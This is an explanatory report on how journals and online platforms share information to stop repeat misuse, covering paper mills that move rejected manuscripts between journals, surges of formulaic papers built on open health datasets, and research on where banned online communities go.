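# Sharing information between publishers and platforms to stop repeat misuse of generative AI

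## Why removing something from one venue often fails

The venues in this report are journals, preprint servers, magazines, online shops, social platforms, model repositories and AI services. They all accept material from people they do not know and can remove it afterwards. A takedown is a venue's removal of content or an account. At a journal, it means a rejection for misconduct or a retraction, which is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a published article.

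A takedown applies only at the venue that made it. *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills* describes what one editor-in-chief did after discovering that fraudsters had targeted his journal. He stopped peer review and demanded raw data, and 30 papers dropped out, almost always because the authors never replied. He also flagged people who had submitted fraudulent papers so that they could not submit again. These steps protected only his journal. The same manuscripts could be sent to another pharmacology journal the same day, and its editor would see them as new submissions from unknown authors.

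Venues try to close that gap by sharing information about what they remove, so that others can recognise the same thing when it arrives. They usually share signals, which are pieces of information that suggest misuse, such as a web address, an email address, a pattern of behaviour or a hash. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and comparing hashes lets two venues discover that they hold the same file without exchanging it. Tech Coalition's *Announcing Lantern*, which introduced a programme for technology companies to exchange signals about child sexual abuse, calls signals clues for further investigation and "not definitive proof of abuse". The venue that receives a signal still has to work out whether anybody did anything wrong.

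### What counts as misuse

Misuse needs a narrow definition, or venues will warn each other about honest people. It means fabricated data or references, false authorship, impersonation, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and fraud. AI assistance is not misuse in itself. AI now produces valid research, including mathematical proofs that a computer has checked step by step, and an AI-authored paper has passed peer review, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. But according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which writes guidance for journals, lists undisclosed AI involvement among the misrepresentations that justify retraction, along with identity theft and fictitious authorship.

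Scholars routinely submit rejected manuscripts to other journals, and doing so is not misuse. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed 456 manuscripts that a journal of social simulation had rejected and found that most were later published elsewhere. A second venue therefore needs to know why the first journal rejected a manuscript, because it learns very little from the rejection alone.

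### The same content, the same actor, the same method

The simplest way for removed content to return is through another venue. A video removed from one platform is uploaded to a second, or a manuscript rejected by one journal is submitted to another. In publishing, the content often reappears under different author names. Wittau, Celik and colleagues (2023), in *Fake paper identification in the pool of withdrawn and rejected manuscripts*, found ten papers that had been withdrawn from or rejected by a pharmacology journal and then appeared in others with largely or wholly different authors. They suspect a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated or mass-produced manuscripts, or places on their author lists. New names also help to hide duplicate submission, the practice of having the same manuscript under review at two or more journals at once. Wittau and colleagues note that Springer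 Nature's software for tracking papers relied on author names, so it could miss a manuscript whose author list had changed. Authors may also withdraw a paper during review without giving a reason, so a mill can send one manuscript to several journals, keep the first acceptance and quietly withdraw the rest.

Publishers made it easy to get around removal from one venue by keeping their submissions to themselves. *A community-driven boost for research integrity* (Cafolla, 2024) describes how publishers worked in silos and how paper mills, knowing this, targeted several of them at once.

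Removing content does not stop the person who sent it from sending more. Venues can respond with a ban list, a list of named people or accounts that one or more of them refuse to serve, but this works only if the listed name belongs to the actor. On a social platform, a banned user can open another account. With a paper mill, the names on the paper mostly belong to customers. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (Porter and McIntosh, 2024) starts from the observation that most people named as authors on a fabricated paper had no part in the research and joined it through a transaction. The same co-authors are unlikely ever to appear together again, so banning them excludes past customers but leaves the mill free to sell to new ones.

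Mills and the brokers who place such papers also change journals. Many universities give credit only for articles in journals listed in the main indexes, such as Scopus and Web of Science. When an index drops a journal, customers stop wanting papers in it, and the broker stays in business by offering them a different one. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) calls this "journal hopping" and documents it at one such business.

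People can reuse a method after a venue removes the paper or bans the user that first employed it. NHANES, a large American health survey, is free to download, and a common way to get a paper out of it is to choose an exposure and a disease, run a regression, and write up the association. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 papers that repeated an analysis someone else in the set had also published. One pairing, of an "oxidative balance score" with kidney disease, appeared six times in a year. The researchers could not tell from the papers alone which came from paper mills and which from newcomers who had not read the literature. Either way, retracting one of the six does not stop others from using the same method. Similarly, a prompt that gets a forbidden image out of an AI company's model still works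 for other people after the company has banned the first user. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts generative AI prompts among the signals that companies shared.

Some publishers have tightened their rules on papers from open health datasets. Maupin and colleagues warn that this may have diverted poor submissions without reducing their number, and that paper mills may move on to other data. Misuse that moves to another venue, target or method after enforcement, instead of stopping, is called displacement. A single venue cannot easily detect displacement, because it receives fewer fakes whether the misuse has stopped or moved elsewhere. COPE's *Potential “paper mills” and what to do about them*, written by publishers' staff in 2020, observed that mills themselves are often discovered only once a pattern appears across several submissions and journals.

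### What generative AI changes

Looking for copies was a good defence when reposting a picture was much easier than making a new one. Someone who wanted a removed picture back online posted the same picture, perhaps cropped or compressed. An ordinary hash fails against even a tiny change, but a perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits an image or video, so it could catch most of what came back. An abuser with an image generator can instead make a new picture of the same victim, and that picture has no earlier copy for a hash to match.

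Maupin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could rewrite published papers well enough to escape plagiarism detection. Three of them independently used OpenAI and Google chatbots to rewrite NHANES papers, with instructions to vary the syntax. They changed the group of people supposedly studied, adjusted the numbers to suit, and ran the results through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that major publishers use. The overall similarity scores were 26%, 19% and 14%, and no single source accounted for more than 5%, a level that, according to Springer Nature's guidance, generally does not indicate plagiarism. Each paper took about two hours to produce, and correcting simple errors typically took another two. The test covered only three manuscripts and one automated check, and Maupin and colleagues do not suggest that the papers would have survived a careful editor or reviewer. But they also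 note in passing, more worryingly, that if a version fails, the model can reword it until one passes.

An unusually low similarity score can help identify AI rewrites of published studies, at least until forgers start aiming for a normal score. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal's associate editor describes more than 20 such rewrites that scored only 2 to 5%, whereas genuine manuscripts typically score 10 to 15%.

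A new persona is cheaper still. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code from a text message, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price at $0.08 for a Meta account, $0.10 for X or Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok or LinkedIn and $0.12 for Amazon. WhatsApp and Telegram cost roughly a dollar. In attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a vendor charges for failures and only one attempt in five succeeds, a ten-cent account costs about fifty cents. This market existed before generative AI, which adds a face, a biography and months of plausible posts in a consistent voice.

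After a takedown, a venue will most readily ban the account and block copies of the removed material. But replacing a banned account costs the offender little, and matching copies fails against anyone who generates a variant.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each venue catches a given fake with probability *d*, independently of the others, then all *k* venues the actor tries will catch it with probability *d*^*k*. The fake therefore gets into at least one venue with probability 1 − *d*^*k*. With *d* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, that probability is about 65%.

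Each of those ten venues could audit itself and correctly find that it stops nine fakes in ten, so the failure is visible only from outside any single venue. A detection rate of 0.9 is also generous for journals, since Richardson and colleagues report that experts agree the vast majority of paper mill products have gone undetected. At *d* = 0.5, five attempts give a 97% chance that at least one fake is accepted.

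Now let the first venue that catches the fake warn the rest, with the actor working through them one at a time. If every later venue receives the warning and recognises the item, the only way in is past the very first check, and the chance of success is 1 − *d*, or 10%, however many venues are left to try. Real warnings are less reliable than that. Say that each later venue recognises the item from the warning with probability *r*, and otherwise falls back on its own check. Its chance of catching the fake rises from *d* to *d* + *r*(1 − *d*), and the actor's overall chance becomes 1 − *d* × [*d* + *r*(1 − *d*)]^(*k*−1). With *d* = 0.9:

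| Venues tried | No sharing (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 26% | 10% |

The outcome depends almost entirely on *r*, which generative AI lowers. If the warning consists of a hash and the actor rewrites the file between attempts, *r* is close to zero and the venues get the results in the left-hand column, however diligently they share warnings.

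The assumption that venues catch fakes independently may not hold, since many journals run the same plagiarism software. If all ten venues applied an identical check, every venue would reach the same result on a given fake, and the actor's chance of getting in somewhere would be 10% even without sharing. Differences between venues raise that chance. Suppose the checks are independent, but nine venues catch 98% of fakes and the tenth catches 18%. The average is still 90%, yet the chance of getting in somewhere is now 85%. For a given average, that chance is lowest when all venues are equally good at catching fakes, and an actor who knows which venue is weakest will go there first. Maupin and colleagues found 44% of their redundant papers in just five of 112 journals, which they think may reflect mills returning to journals that had accepted their papers before.

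The calculation also assumes an actor who never gives up and pays nothing to try again. If a success is worth *V* and an attempt costs *c*, another attempt is worthwhile as long as (1 − *d*)*V* is more than *c*. A co-author of the pharmacology study received an email, probably from a mill, offering $2,000 for each of his papers to publish under other names. If a success is worth that much, an attempt at *d* = 0.9 is worthwhile at any cost below $200. If sharing raises detection at later venues to 0.99, that limit falls to $20. A journal submission that ties up a manuscript for weeks may well cost more than that. A new social media account costs less, but its cost could be raised. Text-message verification for an account averages $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and the rules on photo identification are strict.

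The table also assumes that the first detection comes before the later attempts. With duplicate submission, all ten venues are considering the manuscript at once, so a warning sent with the first rejection may arrive after another journal has accepted it. To catch duplicates, journals have to compare manuscripts when they come in, before anyone has found a problem, which means sharing information about many innocent people.

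### The same arithmetic for an honest author

An honest author submitting to the same ten venues risks a false positive, in which a venue flags an innocent item or person as misuse. If each venue independently makes this mistake 2% of the time and they don't share information, the chance that all ten flag her is 0.02^10, which is effectively zero. If one venue flags her, she can submit elsewhere. But if every venue acts on the first venue's warning, her chance of losing all ten is 2%.

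That would be tolerable if nearly all warnings were about fake papers, but this depends on how common fakes are, which nobody knows. Wittau and colleagues cite estimates from about 2% of papers to 28%. If 2% of 10,000 submissions are fake, the first venue catches 180 of the 200 fakes and wrongly flags 196 of the 9,800 genuine papers, so slightly more than half of its warnings are about genuine papers. If 28% are fake, about one warning in twenty is wrong.

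A paper mill that has been refused nine times can still succeed by trying again elsewhere. Honest authors also recover from a bad decision this way, and sharing information between venues takes the option away from both. Due process protects honest authors by giving them notice, the evidence, a chance to respond, an independent appeal, and a proportionate, time-limited penalty. That can take months, and in the meantime every other venue has to choose between acting on a suspicion and letting the next attempt through.

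## How fraudulent and AI-written papers move between journals

A journal's staff can search later for the papers it rejected to find out what became of them, although the second version may have a new title, wording and authors. Wittau and colleagues ran such a search for *Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology*, whose editor had begun to demand raw data. They started with 2,056 manuscripts that were submitted between 2015 and 2021 but never published there, of which the journal had rejected 1,853 and the authors had withdrawn 203.

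The software condensed each abstract into keywords and a paraphrase, then searched PubMed, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar using both, along with the original title and abstract. Votes from several text-comparison methods then determined whether each hit was the same paper. By this measure, 952 of the manuscripts (46%) had been published in another journal, which is not suspicious by itself.

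Wittau and colleagues looked for papers whose authorship had changed substantially between versions. For each pair of versions, they computed a Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of authors on both lists divided by the number of distinct authors across the two. If a manuscript by A, B, C and D is published under A, E, F and G, the lists share one name out of seven and the coefficient is 0.14. Eleven pairs scored about a third or lower, and ten remained after a manual check.

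In seven of the ten, the two versions had almost the same text, and in all ten they shared figures. One paper came with a guarantee that its named authors, not a paper mill, had generated all the data, but its two versions had no author in common. A third journal had also published that paper under the original names and then withdrawn it. Authors had submitted two of the ten to both journals at the same time. Another resurfaced after more than four years, and Wittau and colleagues suspect that other journals rejected it in between.

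Wittau and colleagues count ten suspect papers, and two of these researchers repeat that figure in a later review, but some accounts of the study give six. The six are probably a subset of the ten. They may be the papers the journal had rejected (authors had withdrawn the other four) or the papers that had kept some of their original authors (the other four had kept none). The two groups of four overlap but are not identical.

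The four withdrawn papers make up 2.0% of all withdrawals, while the six rejected ones make up 0.3% of rejections. Wittau and colleagues think this supports the idea that mills use withdrawal as a tool. The numbers are tiny, but the gap is probably not due to chance. If these ten papers were no more likely than others to be withdrawn rather than rejected, we would expect about one withdrawal among them, and four or more would occur roughly one time in eighty.

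The count of ten in 2,056 is low partly because of the method. The researchers could match only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a paper with a thoroughly rewritten abstract. They also could not detect a fake that went to the next journal under the same names, and would have counted it among the 942 ordinary resubmissions. The method would also miss papers on which a mill sells only one or two author places. The email that offered one of the researchers $2,000 for each of his papers also offered him $1,000 to stay on as author and add names that the sender supplied. Adding two names to a four-author paper gives a coefficient of 0.67, far above the cut-off.

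The editor-in-chief sent the journals that had published the ten papers a detailed report with the matching passages highlighted. Two journals answered. One promised an investigation, but nothing more came of it. The other concluded after 79 days that the authorship of the version submitted to *Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives* involved misconduct, but that the authorship of the version it had published did not. Four and a half months after the reports went out, no journal had retracted a paper or attached a note of concern. The researchers also wrote to the papers' corresponding authors, posing as doctoral students with simple questions about the work, but nobody replied.

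Researchers can also trace paper-mill papers from advertisements selling authorship. *How to fight fake papers* (Wittau and Seifert, 2024) describes how Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, looked for published papers matching the authorships a Russian mill had advertised and found 451 that were possibly the mill's. Because the advertisements appear before publication, this method can find papers that no journal has caught, which a study of retractions would miss. It works only for mills that advertise openly and in enough detail to recognise the paper. Buyers pay according to their position in the author list and the journal's impact factor, so if the first-choice journal rejects a paper, the mill presumably has to find another of similar standing or refund some of the money.

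### A broker's changing list of journals

Richardson and colleagues documented journal hopping at the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a broker that, unusually, names the journals where it guarantees publication on its website. They used the Internet Archive's dated copies of the site to reconstruct how this list changed over six years, and compared it with Scopus and Web of Science records.

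ARDA offered 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. It offered 188 different journals over the whole period, so roughly a hundred left its list even as the list grew sixfold. Scopus indexed 39 of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list and later removed 13 of them (33.3%). It removed 147 (0.5%) of all 27,197 journals that were publishing and in Scopus that year.

A journal on ARDA's list was thus about sixty times as likely to be removed from Scopus, but this does not by itself show that ARDA caused the removals, because brokers look for journals with weak editorial control, and Scopus might have removed many of those anyway. The timing is better evidence of hopping. A group of journals that Scopus removed in 2020 or 2021 all disappeared from ARDA's site in May 2021, and new ones replaced them. The removal dates are approximate, though, because Richardson and colleagues knew only the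 year of each removal, and Scopus sometimes backdates them.

A broker's list of journals is also advertising, and it may include journals where the broker can't place papers. The researchers downloaded the archives of five of the listed journals and found that between 34.0% and 98.7% of the articles in each fell outside the journal's stated subject. For example, a journal about HIV/AIDS care had published an article on roasting hazelnuts. No editor who read the title could have thought it belonged there, so ARDA or a similar broker probably did have a way to get papers into these journals. Of the 188 journals, 17 are suspected of being "hijacked", which means a paper mill has taken over the editorial process of a once legitimate journal.

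The ARDA records show where a broker sent its next customers, but they do not track any single manuscript from a journal that rejected it to one that accepted it. Redirecting customers is still a form of displacement, and indexes can do little to stop it by removing journals at the present rate. Scopus and Web of Science each remove roughly a hundred journals a year, while about ten times as many publish suspected paper mill products.

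### Batches of papers and the editors who let them in

Richardson and colleagues found paper mills' articles in clusters, not scattered as they would be if mills tried each paper at one journal after another. They used PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, to collect reports of the same image appearing in more than one article. They then drew a network in which each article is a point and each shared image is a line between two points. After they discarded groups of fewer than 30 articles, 2,213 articles and 4,188 lines remained in 20 separate groups, the largest with 622 articles.

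Within these groups, software identified tighter clusters, and the articles in nearly every cluster had appeared at about the same time and with a narrow set of publishers. Richardson and colleagues infer that a mill makes a batch of papers from one bank of images, places it at a journal where the mill or a broker has some influence over decisions, and sends the next batch elsewhere when that journal becomes unavailable. The first editor accepts these papers, so there is no rejection to share, as there would be for a manuscript that one editor refuses and another accepts. The useful warning would come after publication, when somebody finds the images, so that other publishers could look for them in their back catalogues. So far those warnings have not achieved much, as journals have retracted 34.1% of the 2,213 articles.

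Nearly all of these articles date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were in general use. A paper mill that can generate a new image for every paper doesn't need a shared bank of images, so its papers would never appear in a network of this kind.

Mills seem to influence journals partly through editors. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so the researchers could test whether any editor had accepted more papers that were later retracted, or criticised on PubPeer, than chance would explain. They flagged 45 editors, including some whose own submissions went unusually often to editors with such a record. The 45 were 0.25% of the journal's editors, but they had handled 1.3% of its articles and 30.2% of those it retracted. Of the 45, 25 had also written articles that the journal retracted. At ten Hindawi journals, the same test on retractions flagged 53 editors, six of them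 at more than one journal.

So it may be an editor who moves between venues, and a system that compares manuscripts will not detect this. Flagged editors are not necessarily corrupt, since some may have been careless, or mills may have found them easy to fool. The study includes *PLOS ONE* partly because the journal publishes the necessary data. Its head of publication ethics makes this point in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), and adds that the same problems affect publishers across the industry. Outsiders cannot run the test on a journal that does not publish its editors' names.

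### The flood of papers from open health data

Formulaic papers based on open health datasets, such as the American health survey NHANES, are the ones most plausibly written with AI's help. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search of ten years of literature found 341 NHANES papers, in 147 journals, that link a single factor to a single condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

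Each of these papers may look acceptable to the editor who receives it. Twenty-eight of them reported a statistically significant link between depression and another factor, such as dietary vitamin C or muscle mass. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for the number of tests across all 28, 13 remained significant. An editor who receives only one of the 28 has no reason to make that correction. In another case, a research group sent a paper on body shape and calcium deposits in the aorta to one journal and, at the same time, a paper on body shape and cognitive impairment to another. Both journals accepted. The papers differ, so this is not duplicate submission, but either editor might have wanted to know about the other paper.

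In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted the papers that mentioned each of 36 health and biomedical datasets in the title or abstract. They fitted a standard forecasting model to the counts from 2014 to 2022 to predict how many papers would follow if earlier trends continued. In 2025, the counts for nine datasets were above the model's 95% range. Together, these nine accounted for 23,005 papers that year, up from 7,655 in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast.

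The excess can't be treated as a count of fake papers, because nine years is a short period on which to base a forecast and a dataset can become popular for good reasons. UK Biobank, one of the nine datasets, has released new data over the period. But titles also became more alike. In 2022, 20% of titles of papers on CDC WONDER, an American public health database, contained the word "trends", and by 2025, 69% did. Papers on genomics, which the researchers used as a comparison, increased only 1.4-fold and showed no such change in their titles. As with the redundant NHANES papers, Spick and colleagues could not easily tell from outside which papers came from paper mills.

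Journals began to refuse these papers in 2025. Two major publishers now automatically reject the vast majority of papers based on public health datasets, according to NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*. The French library school Enssib names PLOS and Frontiers as publishers that changed their policies. The *Journal of Global Health* set reporting guidelines, partly because of concerns, described in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, about how far extracts from the published tables of the Global Burden of Disease Study count as original work.

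If refused authors had simply switched to other data, papers from the older datasets should have fallen as papers from newer ones rose. Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign of that. For six of the nine datasets they say when growth took off:

| Dataset | When growth took off | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 | Country with the largest growth (affiliations, 2022 to 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 2023 | 2.4 times | China (856 to 4,043) |
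| FinnGen (Finnish genetic data) | 2023 | 5.5 times | China |
| Global Burden of Disease | 2023 | 3.2 times | China (427 to 2,389) |
| FAERS (American reports of drug side effects) | 2024 | 5.6 times | China (102 to 843) |
| TriNetX (health records, under licence) | 2025 | 8.0 times | United States (205 to 1,309) |
| CDC WONDER | 2025 | 17.4 times | Pakistan (1 to 553) |

Papers using TriNetX and CDC WONDER surged in the year when journals began turning away NHANES papers. Despite the suggestive timing, the last column indicates that these are mostly not the same authors looking for a new dataset. The growth in NHANES papers came mainly from China, whereas the new TriNetX papers came largely from American medical schools and much of the growth in CDC WONDER papers came from Pakistan. A mill could be selling a similar template to different customers, but the simpler explanation is that the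 method spread to new authors. That makes it expansion rather than displacement, at least up to the end of 2025. Most of the new rules were then only months old, and many of the papers published that year must have been under way before the rules were introduced.

FAERS papers offer the best chance of finding out whether refused authors went to other journals. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) covers two journals that had published most of the FAERS papers that look for side effects a drug's users report unusually often. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 of these papers in 2024, nearly 60% of its output, while rejecting more than 80% of those it received. In late July 2025 it stopped considering them unless its editors had invited them. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* published more than 120 in 2024. Its publisher then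 began requiring authors to confirm such findings in independent data. The journal has rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024 and has published nine since its guidelines changed in 2025.

Nobody has traced the 739 refused papers. Around 600 FAERS papers of this kind came out in 2024, about half of them in these two journals, and by mid-September 2025 the year's total was already higher. That would fit a move to other journals, but it would also fit a backlog, since *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* had been closed to such papers for less than two months. If the refused papers fared as well as those that *Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives* turned away, roughly 46% of them, or about 340, would be published elsewhere. That is more such papers than the two journals together published in 2024. The publisher could check by running the search that Wittau and colleagues used, which requires little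 more than the titles and abstracts the publisher already holds.

Even if it did, and found 340 papers elsewhere, it would be wrong to call them 340 cases of misuse. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who has studied the FAERS papers, told Retraction Watch that they are "useless papers, but they are not fake", then added "Probably." Journals had retracted only two papers based on FAERS. In a comment under the article, a reader who signed as one of the authors it named said that his team had published seven such papers in four years, the work of seven graduate students, and that stricter review would be better than a ban. A publisher that warned others about every FAERS paper it declined would include teams like his in its warnings.

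### Authors with retractions at several publishers

Retractions name authors, so they can be used to track individuals. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) identified 148,508 individual authors across 46,087 retractions in the Retraction Watch database, covering 1997 to early 2026. He identified three quarters of them by the researcher identifiers that the Dimensions database assigns, and nearly all the others by name and institution together.

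Of these authors, 89.5% had a single retraction and 10.5% (15,608 people) had two or more. One per cent had at least five, and thirteen people had at least fifty. The most-retracted author had 129 retractions across three publishers.

In the data, 5,661 authors had retractions at two or more publishers. They made up 3.8% of all authors, but 36% of those with more than one retraction. Among the 1,482 authors with five or more retractions, 855 (58%) had them at more than one publisher. Part of this rise is inevitable, because each additional retraction is another chance to involve a second publisher. Still, a publisher that checked only its own records would miss some retractions for most authors with five or more.

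Oppenlaender's data do not establish that authors with retractions at several publishers were caught at one and then moved to the next. The median delay between publication and retraction was 558 days at Elsevier, 940 at Wiley and 1,568 at PLOS, so an author could easily have published at all three before any of them retracted anything. Detecting such moves would require counting the papers that authors submitted after their first retraction, which the analysis does not do. The figure for multiple publishers also includes people with papers at both Hindawi and Wiley, which Oppenlaender counted separately although Wiley owns Hindawi.

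Some people named on retracted papers did nothing wrong. Publishers retract papers for honest error as well as for fraud, and some authors may not have known what a colleague had done. In August 2025, *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* retracted a FAERS paper because it listed a co-author who had never agreed to be on it. He would count as an author with a retraction in a database like this one.

A large share of authors have only one retraction, perhaps because mills sell each customer a single paper or because most co-authors are innocent. Either way, a ban list drawn from these records would consist mostly of people with only one retraction.

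### Fraud that nobody has flagged

Richardson and colleagues combined specialists' lists of suspected paper mill products, 32,786 in total, and estimated that the number appearing each year doubles every 1.5 years. Retractions double every 3.3 years, papers with PubPeer comments every 3.6, and all publications every 15. If those rates held for six years, the annual number of suspected mill papers would grow to 16 times its starting level, and retractions to about 3.5 times theirs.

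The growth figures may not hold, because more people now search for paper mill products, with better tools, and this could account for some of the growth. Richardson and colleagues accept that the scale of fraud might always have been large. That doubt applies less to the gap between the number of papers suspected and the number acted on. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected products published up to 2020, Retraction Watch reported. Extrapolating from current trends, the researchers expect that only about a quarter of suspected products will ever be retracted, and that about a tenth will ever be in a journal that an index has dropped.

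Other problematic papers are on nobody's list. Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*, looked for some in a branch of genetics that paper mills are known to favour. They mapped about 154,000 papers so that those with similar abstracts lay close together, and found that the retracted ones clustered. One dense cluster held 452 papers, of which 416 had the bone cancer osteosarcoma in the title and 340 followed one of a few fixed title formats. From this cluster they took 325 papers that no journal had retracted and no PubPeer user had commented on, and checked the figures with software that looks for duplicated images. The software flagged 124 of the papers (38%).

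A flag from such software is a reason to check a paper, but Lou and colleagues do not treat it as proof. They also chose the patch because it was full of known problems, so the 38% is weak evidence about the field at large. But it does suggest that some papers in patches like this one may be unflagged only because nobody has checked them yet.

A researcher can recognise a paper at its second journal only if something has stayed the same, such as the abstract, an image or a name. Chatbots can already reword a paper well enough to pass a plagiarism check, and the paper mills that change their manuscripts most between submissions are the least likely to appear in counts of papers that move between journals. Submission records would reveal these moves, but each publisher has only its own. Wittau and colleagues proposed that publishers enter at least each submission's title, abstract and author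 names into a common database, including rejected and withdrawn submissions. That would make it possible to follow a manuscript from its first journal onwards, before anybody had decided that it was fake.

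## Where banned users, communities and AI tools go next

Researchers can seldom track a rejected manuscript to the next journal it is submitted to. Banned online communities often move in public, so it is easier to test the common claim that bans only move the problem elsewhere.

### Communities that left Reddit

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who believed their looks doomed them to loneliness. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. The researchers collected over 6 million posts by 138,000 users from the 120 days before and the 120 days after each move. They fitted one straight line to daily activity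 before the move and another to daily activity after it, and measured the move's effect as the gap between the lines on the day of the move.

At r/The_Donald, daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average, active users by 65% and newcomers by 30%. In the incel community, posts fell by 73% and active users by 116%. A drop of more than 100% is possible only because the community had been growing fast and was well above its earlier average by the time of the ban.

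These figures describe the drop at the moment of the move. The totals for the two 120-day periods, from the same dataset, look different:

| Community | Users before | Users after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The Trump site had about half as many users as its subreddit, and the incel site had an eighth as many as its own, but neither community wrote much less than before. The comparison is rough because the Reddit archive has gaps and the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 probably increased posting on the Trump site.

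Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 usernames on both r/The_Donald and its successor site. These users had been unusually active on Reddit, averaging 127 posts each against 37 for the whole community. After the move they typically posted a little over half as much as before, which is some reassurance that bans do not drive people to post more. But the matched names covered only about a fifth of the new site's users, and about an eighth of users on the incels' new site, so nobody knows how active most of the posters had been on Reddit.

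Toxicity complicates the result further. Software scored the toxicity of posts that mentioned one of each community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminism. On the Trump site, the share of these posts rated toxic rose by 42% relative to its earlier level, then gradually fell. Among the incels, it did not change significantly. If the 42% rise applied to all posts on the Trump site, 55% fewer posts would mean about a third less toxic material than on the subreddit (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64), but 10% fewer would mean about a quarter more (0.90 × 1.42 = 1.28). Both estimates of toxic material are probably too high, because members also mentioned those targets less often.

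### How many members follow

Members are more likely to follow a banned community to another platform if it matters a great deal to them. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared two banned subreddits that partly relocated to Voat, an unmoderated imitation of Reddit. GreatAwakening promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, and FatPeopleHate mocked fat people. The researchers estimated the number of migrants from matching usernames and from the surge in new Voat users after each ban. About 20% of GreatAwakening's 24,569 users left Reddit entirely for Voat, compared with 4% of FatPeopleHate's 70,739. Most FatPeopleHate users (65%) stayed on Reddit and never joined Voat.

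Some users moved to other forums within Reddit. Of the GreatAwakening users who stayed on Reddit, 70% took part in r/The_Donald after the ban, whereas 6% of the remaining FatPeopleHate users joined a forum on a similar subject. On Voat, members of both communities generally posted less than they had on Reddit, but the toxic share of what they posted rose from 28% to 36% for GreatAwakening and from 25% to 35% for FatPeopleHate.

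Activity on another platform can rise sharply after a ban, even if only 4% of the banned community moves there. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) counted posts and comments in the corresponding Voat communities for 90 days before and after each Reddit ban. The count rose from 180 to 46,750 for FatPeopleHate and from 3,727 to 36,051 for GreatAwakening. FatPeopleHate was so large that a small fraction of its members could make a Voat forum busy.

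Ahmed also measured how much people on Voat talked about moving there, using a sample of 609 items that one person had labelled. In the FatPeopleHate community, the number of items about migration rose from about 7 to about 260, but their share fell from 3.8% to 0.6% because other activity grew much faster. In GreatAwakening, the share showed no clear change, although activity had grown nearly tenfold. A platform that watched only the share would have concluded that people had stopped arriving. Keyword software found only 13% of the migration talk. Ahmed did not match users between the sites, so the counts cannot show how many of the new posters came from Reddit.

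### A forum forced offline and influencers banned

Reddit can close a subreddit with one decision, but a forum with its own website can stay online as long as some company will host it. Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organised harassment, had long relied on Cloudflare to protect it from attacks meant to overload the site. After a public campaign, Cloudflare stopped protecting it on 3 September 2022. Other protection companies and a domain provider then dropped the forum too, and several of the world's largest network operators blocked traffic to it. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) compares the forum's activity and estimated web traffic before and after Cloudflare's decision, using a complete record of its 10.1 million public posts to measure activity.

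The forum went down completely for about a week in September and another in October. Members moved to Telegram and to spare web addresses, then returned when the main site did. By the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic had fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, but half of the core members remained. Activity at the forum's main rival did not change significantly, so most of the lost posting does not seem to have gone there. The forum was easy to restore because its owner had full control of its content. The owner eventually hosted the site with a company he or she had founded.

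Counts of posts miss people who only read. In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) used Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which reflect interest in a person regardless of which platform that person now uses. They studied 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing those already banned with those banned later. Twelve months after a ban, searches were 63% lower and page views 43% lower than they would otherwise have been. The effect was smaller for the third of influencers who had received the most attention beforehand. Temporary bans also reduced attention.

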